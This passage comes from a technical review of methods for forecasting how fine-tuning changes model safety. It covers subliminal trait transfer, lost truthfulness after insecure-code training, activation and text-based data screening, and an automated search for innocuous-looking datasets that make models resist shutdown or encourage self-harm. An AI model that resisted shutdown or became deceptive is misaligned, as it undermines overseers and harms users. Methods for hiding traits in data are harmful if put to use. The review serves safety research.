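3. Its inner product with the teacher's movement is Δθ_T·Δθ_S = η‖JΔθ_T‖², which can't be negative.

The student moves partly toward the teacher unless the teacher's movement has no first-order effect on the outputs used for training. If the teacher took a gradient step on a trait loss L_T with learning rate η_T, then Δθ_T = −η_T∇L_T, and the student's L_T is forecast to change by −(η/η_T)‖JΔθ_T‖². With the same exception, this change is negative, so the trait is forecast to grow stronger whatever the inputs are about.

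This argument doesn't cover Adam. Suppose the teacher moved by (1, 1.5) and J is the single row (2, −1). A plain gradient step for the student is proportional to (1, −0.5), and its inner product with the teacher's movement is 0.25. Adam's first step changes both parameters by the same magnitude, in proportion to (1, −1), so the inner product is −0.5. The theorem also doesn't cover a long run, in which J changes and the student may drift in other directions. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive a similar one-step guarantee for a network's class predictions and find that it no longer holds strictly over many steps.

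### How much of the trait gets through

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tracked the effect through full training runs on a small network. The teacher learned to classify handwritten digits. The student saw only random noise and learned to match three extra teacher outputs that had no assigned meaning. The student still classified 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

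At each step, the researchers compared the gradient for matching the teacher with the gradient for classifying digits. The inner product was positive on 78% of steps, but the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. When they removed the overlap from every step with a positive inner product, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the teacher's outputs as well as before. A forecast for one step would have shown a negligible gain, but over a few hundred steps these gains produced the ability to classify digits. The calculation required labeled digits, so a forecaster can find a hidden shift this way only by testing for the right trait.

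Zhang and Chen estimated in advance how much of a trait would transfer. They trained networks on digits and clothing, trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, and had the student match only the teacher's digit outputs. From the linear approximation, they calculated what share of the relevant weight change was visible in those outputs. That share was close to zero for a small convolutional network, 0.11 for a simple fully connected one and 0.73 for a simulated quantum network. The students confused the two items about 0%, 41% and 95% as often as their teachers, so the estimates ranked the networks correctly but did not accurately predict how much would transfer.

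In language models, the effect also occurs when the theorem's premises don't hold. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small Pythia models on numbers from teachers with a favorite animal. The table shows how often the student's probability of naming the animal exceeded that of every control student, and the median rise in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
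|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random weights before pretraining, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different random weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Only the first row meets the premise of identical starting weights, and it shows by far the strongest transfer. The weaker effects in the other rows need another explanation, which may partly be number frequencies. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the same-model effect remained in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Statistically comparing a teacher's numbers with an unbiased model's might therefore catch some cases that a reader would miss.

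The signal can also be concentrated in a few tokens. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* traces most of the transfer to rare positions where teachers with different biases would choose different tokens. Finding those positions requires access to the teachers as well as the text.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, predicted which traits would transfer without computing a weight update. For each of 16 animals, they measured how the teacher's prompt shifted the original model's activations, then added that shift to the model without the prompt. The rate at which the model with the added shift named the animal correlated at 0.75 with the rate at which the trained student named it. The four animals that the model with the added shift never named did not transfer at all. Tang and colleagues found a similar correlation in Pythia,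 but it disappeared once they accounted for the strength of the teacher's preference, which is easier to measure.

The two groups also disagree about the optimizer. Blank and colleagues concluded that language models need an adaptive optimizer such as Adam for subliminal learning, because a few very large gradients otherwise dominate. Tang and colleagues produced the effect with plain gradient descent by using a much higher learning rate. With momentum, the signal can enter the optimizer's running average and reach the weights only later, according to *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026).

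A forecaster should also test for related traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can acquire a similar trait, such as a preference for a related color, more strongly than they acquire the teacher's own trait.

### Measured losses of truthfulness

Schreiber and Goldstein's GPT-4o results show that a refusal forecast may be of little use for predicting truthfulness. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and StrongREJECT measures refusals of harmful requests.

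| Test | Original GPT-4o | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, refusals | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| TruthfulQA, accuracy | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Deception test, accuracy | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |

The reported loss on TruthfulQA is 19.5 points relative to the model trained on secure code and 12 points relative to the original model. The secure-code control makes general forgetting an unlikely cause, but TruthfulQA doesn't compare answers with the model's beliefs, so the drop could include mistakes as well as lies.

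Among the open models fine-tuned on insecure code, truthfulness fell significantly in 13 combinations of model and seed, and general alignment in 7. Both fell in only 5 of the 15 affected combinations. Of the 12 models that reckless medical advice had misaligned, only 7 became less truthful. Using general misalignment to forecast losses of truthfulness would therefore miss many after insecure code and predict too many after bad medical advice.

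Early stopping avoided the loss of truthfulness in 11 of the 13 cases, with an average of 99% of the coding task learned. In two of those 11, the loss became significant only after step 40 of 43, so it may be noise. In the remaining two of the 13, truthfulness fell before the model had learned much of the task. The last safe checkpoint for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base was step 3, with 6% of the task learned, and for Llama-3.1-70B it was step 12, with none. In runs like these, a forecast is useful only if it comes within the first few steps.

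### No direct test of an honesty forecast

No published study appears to compare the predicted effect of one fine-tuning step on honesty or sycophancy with the measured effect. Qi and colleagues tested their forecasts only on harmful requests from HarmBench. Chang and colleagues used facts in their logit test, but they moved the weights along the gradient of the answer they were measuring and did not apply pressure to lie.

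A direct test could compute an honesty gradient from one set of facts, apply ordinary optimizer steps, and then measure the model's answers about other facts, both with and without pressure. Reporting these answers separately would show whether a step changed the model's beliefs or its honesty under pressure. The test questions should also include negations and rewordings that the forecaster did not use to compute the gradient.

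## Alternatives: reading the data, reading activations, or trying the step

The most direct way to find out how an update will affect safety is to apply it to a copy of the model, run the safety tests and discard the copy. Other methods predict the result of a whole run, either from the text of the training data or from the model's internal activations. A forecast based on weight gradients is worthwhile only if it takes less work than these methods or predicts something they can't.

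### Trying the update on a copy

A trial update has no linearization error, because the developer measures the changed model directly. Qi and colleagues used such trials to check ASCENT's forecasts.

Suppose a developer wants to compare 1,000 candidate batches on 200 harmful prompts. A first-order forecast replaces 200,000 test results with one safety gradient and 1,000 inner products, but it still needs the gradient of each candidate batch, which takes a forward and a backward pass over the batch's examples. A trial needs the same gradient to produce the update, so forecasting doesn't avoid that computation.

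To compare the totals, let one unit be a forward pass over one token. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute, so a gradient takes 3 units per token. Suppose each batch has 16 examples of 300 tokens, and each harmful prompt has 50 tokens. The proxy is the log-probability of a 12-token refusal. For judged answers, the model writes 200 tokens per prompt, and a judge of the same size reads the prompt and the answer.

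| Method | Gradients of 1,000 batches | Safety measurement | Total, in millions of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order forecast | 14.4 | 0.04 | 14.4 |
| Trial with the refusal proxy | 14.4 | 12.4 | 26.8 |
| Trial with judged answers | 14.4 | 100.1 | 114.5 |

The forecast takes about an eighth of the work of a trial with judged answers, but only 46% less work than a trial on the same proxy. If the candidates' own gradients were left out of the count, the forecast would appear to take 1/325 of the work of that second trial. The saving shrinks when training examples are longer, falling to 11% at 2,000 tokens per example.

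For plain gradient descent, a developer can avoid the candidates' backward passes. The inner product of the safety gradient and a batch's gradient is the rate at which the batch's loss changes along the safety gradient, so the developer can move the weights slightly in that direction and compare each batch's loss before and after. This takes two forward passes per batch and reduces the total from 14.4 to about 9.6 million units. Adam's rescaling complicates the shortcut because it depends on the whole batch's gradient.

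### When a forecast saves work

The forecast saves compute because one safety gradient can be reused for many candidates. For a single update, a trial with the proxy takes two forward passes over the test prompts, one before the update and one after. The safety gradient takes the equivalent of three. The two methods take the same compute for two candidates, and the forecast takes less for three or more.

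An ordinary training run has only one candidate per step, and the optimizer computes its gradient anyway. The safety measurement after one step also serves as the "before" measurement for the next, so tracking the proxy directly takes one forward pass per step. That is a third of the work of computing a new safety gradient each time. The forecast takes less work than direct tracking only if the developer can reuse the same safety gradient for more than three steps. At ASCENT's 16-step interval, it takes about a fifth as much.

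Trying a step requires a way to undo a rejected update. A second copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but with LoRA the developer only has to save the small adapter.

Trials with judged answers also have a noise problem when there are many candidates. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of complying with each harmful request, and none of the 1,000 updates changes this. With 200 sampled answers per update, the measured compliance rate has a standard error of 2.1 points, so the worst-looking update would appear about 7 points more harmful than average by chance. The proxy has no sampling noise, so it is better for a first ranking, with judged answers reserved for the few updates that look most dangerous.

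A safety gradient can also show which parts of an update to dampen, as in ASCENT, whereas a trial produces a single score for the whole update.

### Trying part of a run

A developer can extend the trial to a short part of the planned run and use the result to predict the end. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, ask how long such a probing run should be. They study the final score on the fine-tuning task, not safety. They model the prediction error after an amount of computation c as

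error(c) = E₀ + Kc^(−α)

Here E₀ is the error that probing can't remove, K sets the size of the rest, and α sets how fast it falls. If each unit of computation costs λ, and γ converts this cost into the same units as the error, then the best length is

c* = (αK/(γλ))^(1/(α + 1))

With α = 1, the best length for a probing run halves if computation becomes four times as expensive. Estimating K and α takes repeated probing runs of several lengths, so this approach makes most sense for a company that fine-tunes similar models many times.

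The formula assumes that uncertainty falls smoothly, and Luo and colleagues limit their argument to a stable phase of training. Safety does not always follow this pattern. In Wang and colleagues' 6,250-step Dolly run, most of the safety loss came after the weights' early drift had slowed, so a short probe could have looked reassuring.

### Projecting the data on a trait direction

Activation methods look for signs of a trait in how the original model processes the training data. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, trait directions of the kind that Concept Influence uses. A researcher can find one by subtracting the average activation on answers without the trait from the average on answers with it. The projection difference, which Kowal and colleagues compared with Concept Influence, then gives a training answer y to a prompt x the score

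score = v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where v is the persona vector, a the activation and y′ the model's own answer. If the training answer lies at 5 along the "evil" direction and the model's own answer at 1, the score is 4. Subtracting the model's own answer matters because training has little to teach if the model already answers that way.

The method needs a direction that stays meaningful as the model changes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) is somewhat encouraging, because it found that directions for four traits, extracted early in the pretraining of an OLMo 3 model, still steered the finished chat model. But *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the usual way of finding directions fails for some traits, though a direction taken from a related fine-tuned model can work instead. That study leaves open whether a model's full set of trait directions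 survives fine-tuning.

DataShield applies a similar projection to refusals, in three steps:

1. Take 100 harmful prompts, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. At each layer, subtract the average activation on the refusals from the average on the harmful answers to get a compliance direction.
2. Choose the layer where this direction best separates the two kinds of answers, measured by the share of the variance along it that lies between the groups rather than within them.
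3. Score each training example by how much further along the direction its answer lies than the model's own answer would.

To save time, Zhang and colleagues replace the model's own answer in step 3 with the activation at the last token of the prompt. They report that the resulting scores correlated with GPT-4's compliance ratings at above 0.9. That check compared averages for whole datasets, so it doesn't show how accurate the shortcut is for single examples.

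They then fine-tuned separate models on the 1,000 examples that each method ranked riskiest and the 1,000 it ranked safest. The table shows attack success rates on DirectHarm4, a set of direct harmful requests, with the riskiest group first. Llama Guard reads the text, bi-directional anchoring and GradSafe compare gradients, and DataShield uses activations.

| Model and data | Llama Guard | Bi-directional anchoring | GradSafe | DataShield |
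|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 43.8% / 18.8% | 51.3% / 30.0% | 30.5% / 36.5% | 63.8% / 1.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 82.5% / 66.8% | 79.3% / 55.5% | 77.5% / 65.0% | 91.0% / 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 40.3% / 18.8% | 28.5% / 4.0% | 9.0% / 43.0% | 47.0% / 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 40.8% / 55.3% | 75.8% / 31.5% | 66.0% / 37.3% | 84.8% / 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 44.3% / 27.5% | 37.3% / 12.3% | 27.8% / 33.5% | 45.5% / 0.0% |
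| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 80.0% / 51.0% | 72.5% / 46.5% | 53.8% / 54.0% | 83.5% / 10.2% |

The average gap between the two groups was 66 points for DataShield, 27 for bi-directional anchoring, 16 for Llama Guard and slightly below zero for GradSafe. DataShield's advantage was largest for the safest group, which matters most for a filter. LARF, another activation method, also found safe groups much more reliably than the gradient methods.

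This is strong evidence against those two gradient scores but weaker evidence against gradients in general. Bi-directional anchoring uses only the first ten tokens of an answer, and GradSafe pairs each training prompt with the answer "Sure", so it does not use the training answer. The comparison does not include SQSD or GradShield, which use fuller gradient information.

### Injecting the data into the untuned model

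Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict how often the finished model will show a behavior, which ranking examples doesn't do. They call this task Data2Behavior. Their method runs the training examples through the original model and averages the activations at the last token of each example. It then multiplies this average by a coefficient and adds it to the model's activations while the model answers test questions, without changing the weights.

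The researchers tested the method on Qwen3-14B. Four datasets looked neutral but came from a process designed to create a preference for an animal, a place or a politician. Four others tested safety.

| Training data and measured behavior | Before | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden preference: panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Hidden preference: the UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
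| Hidden preference: Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| Hidden preference: New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Benign instructions with safety topics: unsafe answers | 40.8% | 47.3% | 41.9% |
| Benign instructions without safety topics: unsafe answers | 40.8% | 52.1% | 44.9% |
| Secure code: unsafe answers | 40.8% | 45.1% | 47.9% |
| Insecure code: unsafe answers | 40.8% | 44.9% | 45.4% |

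The forecast had the right direction in seven of eight cases, but its predicted sizes were unreliable. It predicted more unsafe answers after the instruction datasets than after the code datasets, but the opposite happened. The failure on New York City probably came from a general effect of fine-tuning, because a control dataset without the hidden preference lowered the rate to 0.8%. An average of the training data can't represent every change that optimization causes.

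Choosing the coefficient is a bigger problem for a real forecast. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but someone who doesn't know the outcome has no clear way to choose among them. For instructions without safety topics, the forecast was 46.9% at a coefficient of 1, 52.1% at 2 and 1.1% at 3, where the model's answers broke down. For instructions with safety topics, subtracting the average raised the unsafe rate about as much as adding it did, so part of that forecast may come from disturbing the model rather than from information in the data.

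The method took 18% to 27% as much GPU time as fine-tuning for Qwen3-14B, and 10% to 12% as much for a Gemma 3 model. Four examples were enough to predict a rise in the preference for Reagan, but every example in that dataset carried the hidden preference. The researchers leave mixtures of ordinary and biased data for future work.

### Which questions will get worse answers

Activations can also help predict which answers fine-tuning will damage. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) recorded a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning it on narrow, mostly harmful data. It projected the activations onto 150 random directions, squared the results and used a regression to predict how well aligned each answer would be after fine-tuning. On questions held out from the regression, the predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment,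 or a correlation of roughly 0.45 to 0.71.

The regression needs the fine-tuned model's scores on some questions before it can predict the others, so a developer can't use it to find out in advance whether a dataset is dangerous. It could help developers choose test questions, since a safety test built from questions whose scores rarely change would miss much of the damage.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) compare the preferred and rejected answers in DPO data using a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features that people can try to interpret. Features that are significantly more common in the preferred answers suggest what the model will learn. Using this pipeline, they found that training on Dolci, a public preference dataset, made a model less resistant to jailbreaks than it had been before preference training.

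### Language models that read the dataset

A forecaster with no access to weights or activations can still make predictions by reading the data. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces AlignmentForecastBench to measure how well this works. Each of its more than 5,000 questions names a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a failure mode such as deception or sycophancy. The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning will make the failure significantly more common.

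The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. For each failure mode, a model answers 200 multiple-choice questions 20 times each, and exactly one option per question is misaligned. An increase in misaligned answers counts only if it is statistically significant and exceeds the drift that benign fine-tuning causes in the same model. For example, if ordinary question-and-answer data already make a model more compliant with harmful requests, a similar rise after training on another dataset doesn't count.

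The test uses the five strongest models and datasets that the forecasters had not trained on. The failure became more common in about 22% of the test cases.

| Forecaster | AUC |
|---|---|
| The model being fine-tuned, forecasting its own behavior | 0.448 |
| Frontier models with a direct prompt | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on the forecasting task | 0.682 |
| Frontier models shown results from weaker models on the same data | 0.72–0.76 |
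| Four-signal forecaster | 0.801 |

The best forecaster combines two language models with a logistic regression. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report on harmful patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scores how coherently the data push a model toward each failure. The regression uses Gemini's score for the failure being predicted, its highest score for any failure, the failure's usual frequency, and the model's rate of that failure before fine-tuning. When all four inputs are average, the predicted probability is 12%. Raising both Gemini scores by one standard deviation increases it to 48%.

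The forecaster's probabilities were also fairly accurate. Its mean squared error (the Brier score) was 0.134, compared with 0.173 for always predicting the average rate of 22%. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals in a prompt, ranked cases almost as well, with an AUC of 0.785, but its Brier score was 0.206.

Reading the data helped most with choosing between datasets. Within a single failure mode, the AUC was about 0.80 with the reading and 0.70 without it. Within a single dataset, it was 0.84 either way. The forecaster has little information about how a particular model will respond, since only one weak signal depends on the model. The 426 test cases come from only 27 fine-tuned models and nine datasets. Across 200 random splits, the AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

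Using good forecasts to filter training data did not clearly help. Chen, Lee and colleagues used the forecasts to remove 24% of the examples from a sample of UltraChat, a public set of conversations. On the multiple-choice questions, this reduced the misalignment caused by fine-tuning in all four models of the main comparison. But for GPT-4.1, removing the same number of examples at random reduced it more. The researchers also ran Petri, an audit in which one model talks to the model being tested for up to 30 turns and another scores the conversation from 1 to 10, with higher scores for more concerning behavior. GPT-4.1 scored 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on all the data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The last two scores were statistically indistinguishable.

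### Datasets with surprising side effects

A dataset's harmful influence is hardest to detect by reading when it has no obvious connection to the text. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for sets of about 150 examples that look like ordinary training data but cause one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. One dataset contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

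The search used Qwen3-1.7B and produced 9,119 candidates. A stricter judge confirmed the side effect in 6,575 of them. When the researchers fine-tuned five other models on these datasets, 72% had the intended effect in all five. This suggests much of the risk comes from the data, so a forecast that ignores the model's weights can still be useful. However, the share fell to 53% for datasets whose effect was hardest to guess from the text, so forecasting from the data alone may be least reliable for them.

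Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read a sample of the datasets and chose which of the eight behaviors each would cause. They were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets cause several behaviors and any of them counted as correct. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%, but this overstates how well it can predict a dataset's effects. About 67% of the datasets caused resistance to shutdown, so always giving that answer would have beaten the researchers. When only the intended behavior counted as correct, the model scored 57% and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

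One of the search methods uses a gradient forecast to create the datasets. It trains a generator to write examples and rewards it for each one. The reward is an estimate of how much one fine-tuning step on the example would raise the log-probability of an answer with the behavior relative to that of a neutral answer. Ye and colleagues report that the method consistently produced datasets that changed behavior after full fine-tuning runs. One-step gradients can therefore guide a search toward data with effects that human readers miss, but this doesn't show that they would reliably pick out such data from a large collection.

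### What each method needs and predicts

| Method | What it needs | What it predicts | Compared with gradient scores on the same data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial update | Weights, the update and a safety test | Safety change from one step | Yes, in the ASCENT test, where trials supplied the measured changes |
| Persona-vector projection | Activations and a trait direction | Ranking of examples by their effect over a run | Yes, with influence functions |
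| DataShield | Activations and 100 pairs of answers | Ranking of examples by their effect over a run | Yes, with bi-directional anchoring and GradSafe |
| Data2Behavior | Activations and a coefficient | Rate of a behavior after a run | No |
| Regression on prompt activations | Activations and some scores from the fine-tuned model | Which questions get worse answers after a run | No |
| Four-signal forecaster | Text, results from earlier runs and the original model's answers | Probability of a failure after a run | No |

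Of the three methods, only trying the step uses the actual weight change. The other two don't account for the learning rate or the optimizer's running averages, so their forecasts would be the same for a tiny step and a huge one. They are better suited to choosing data before a run than to checking a particular update during it. For closed models, reading the data may be the only option.

No method consistently won the direct comparisons. DataShield clearly beat two gradient scores, but persona-vector projections were less reliable than influence functions when the training data had little in common with the test questions. SafeTulu's gradient filter beat a judge that read the text when both removed 20% of the data, though not clearly at 10%.

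The datasets with surprising side effects would make a harder test, because a method could not succeed just by recognizing harmful text. The collection contains about 986,000 examples, roughly as many as Reddy and colleagues scored in about an hour. Applying gradient, activation and text-based forecasts to the whole collection should therefore be practical, and the fine-tuning results needed to check them already exist.
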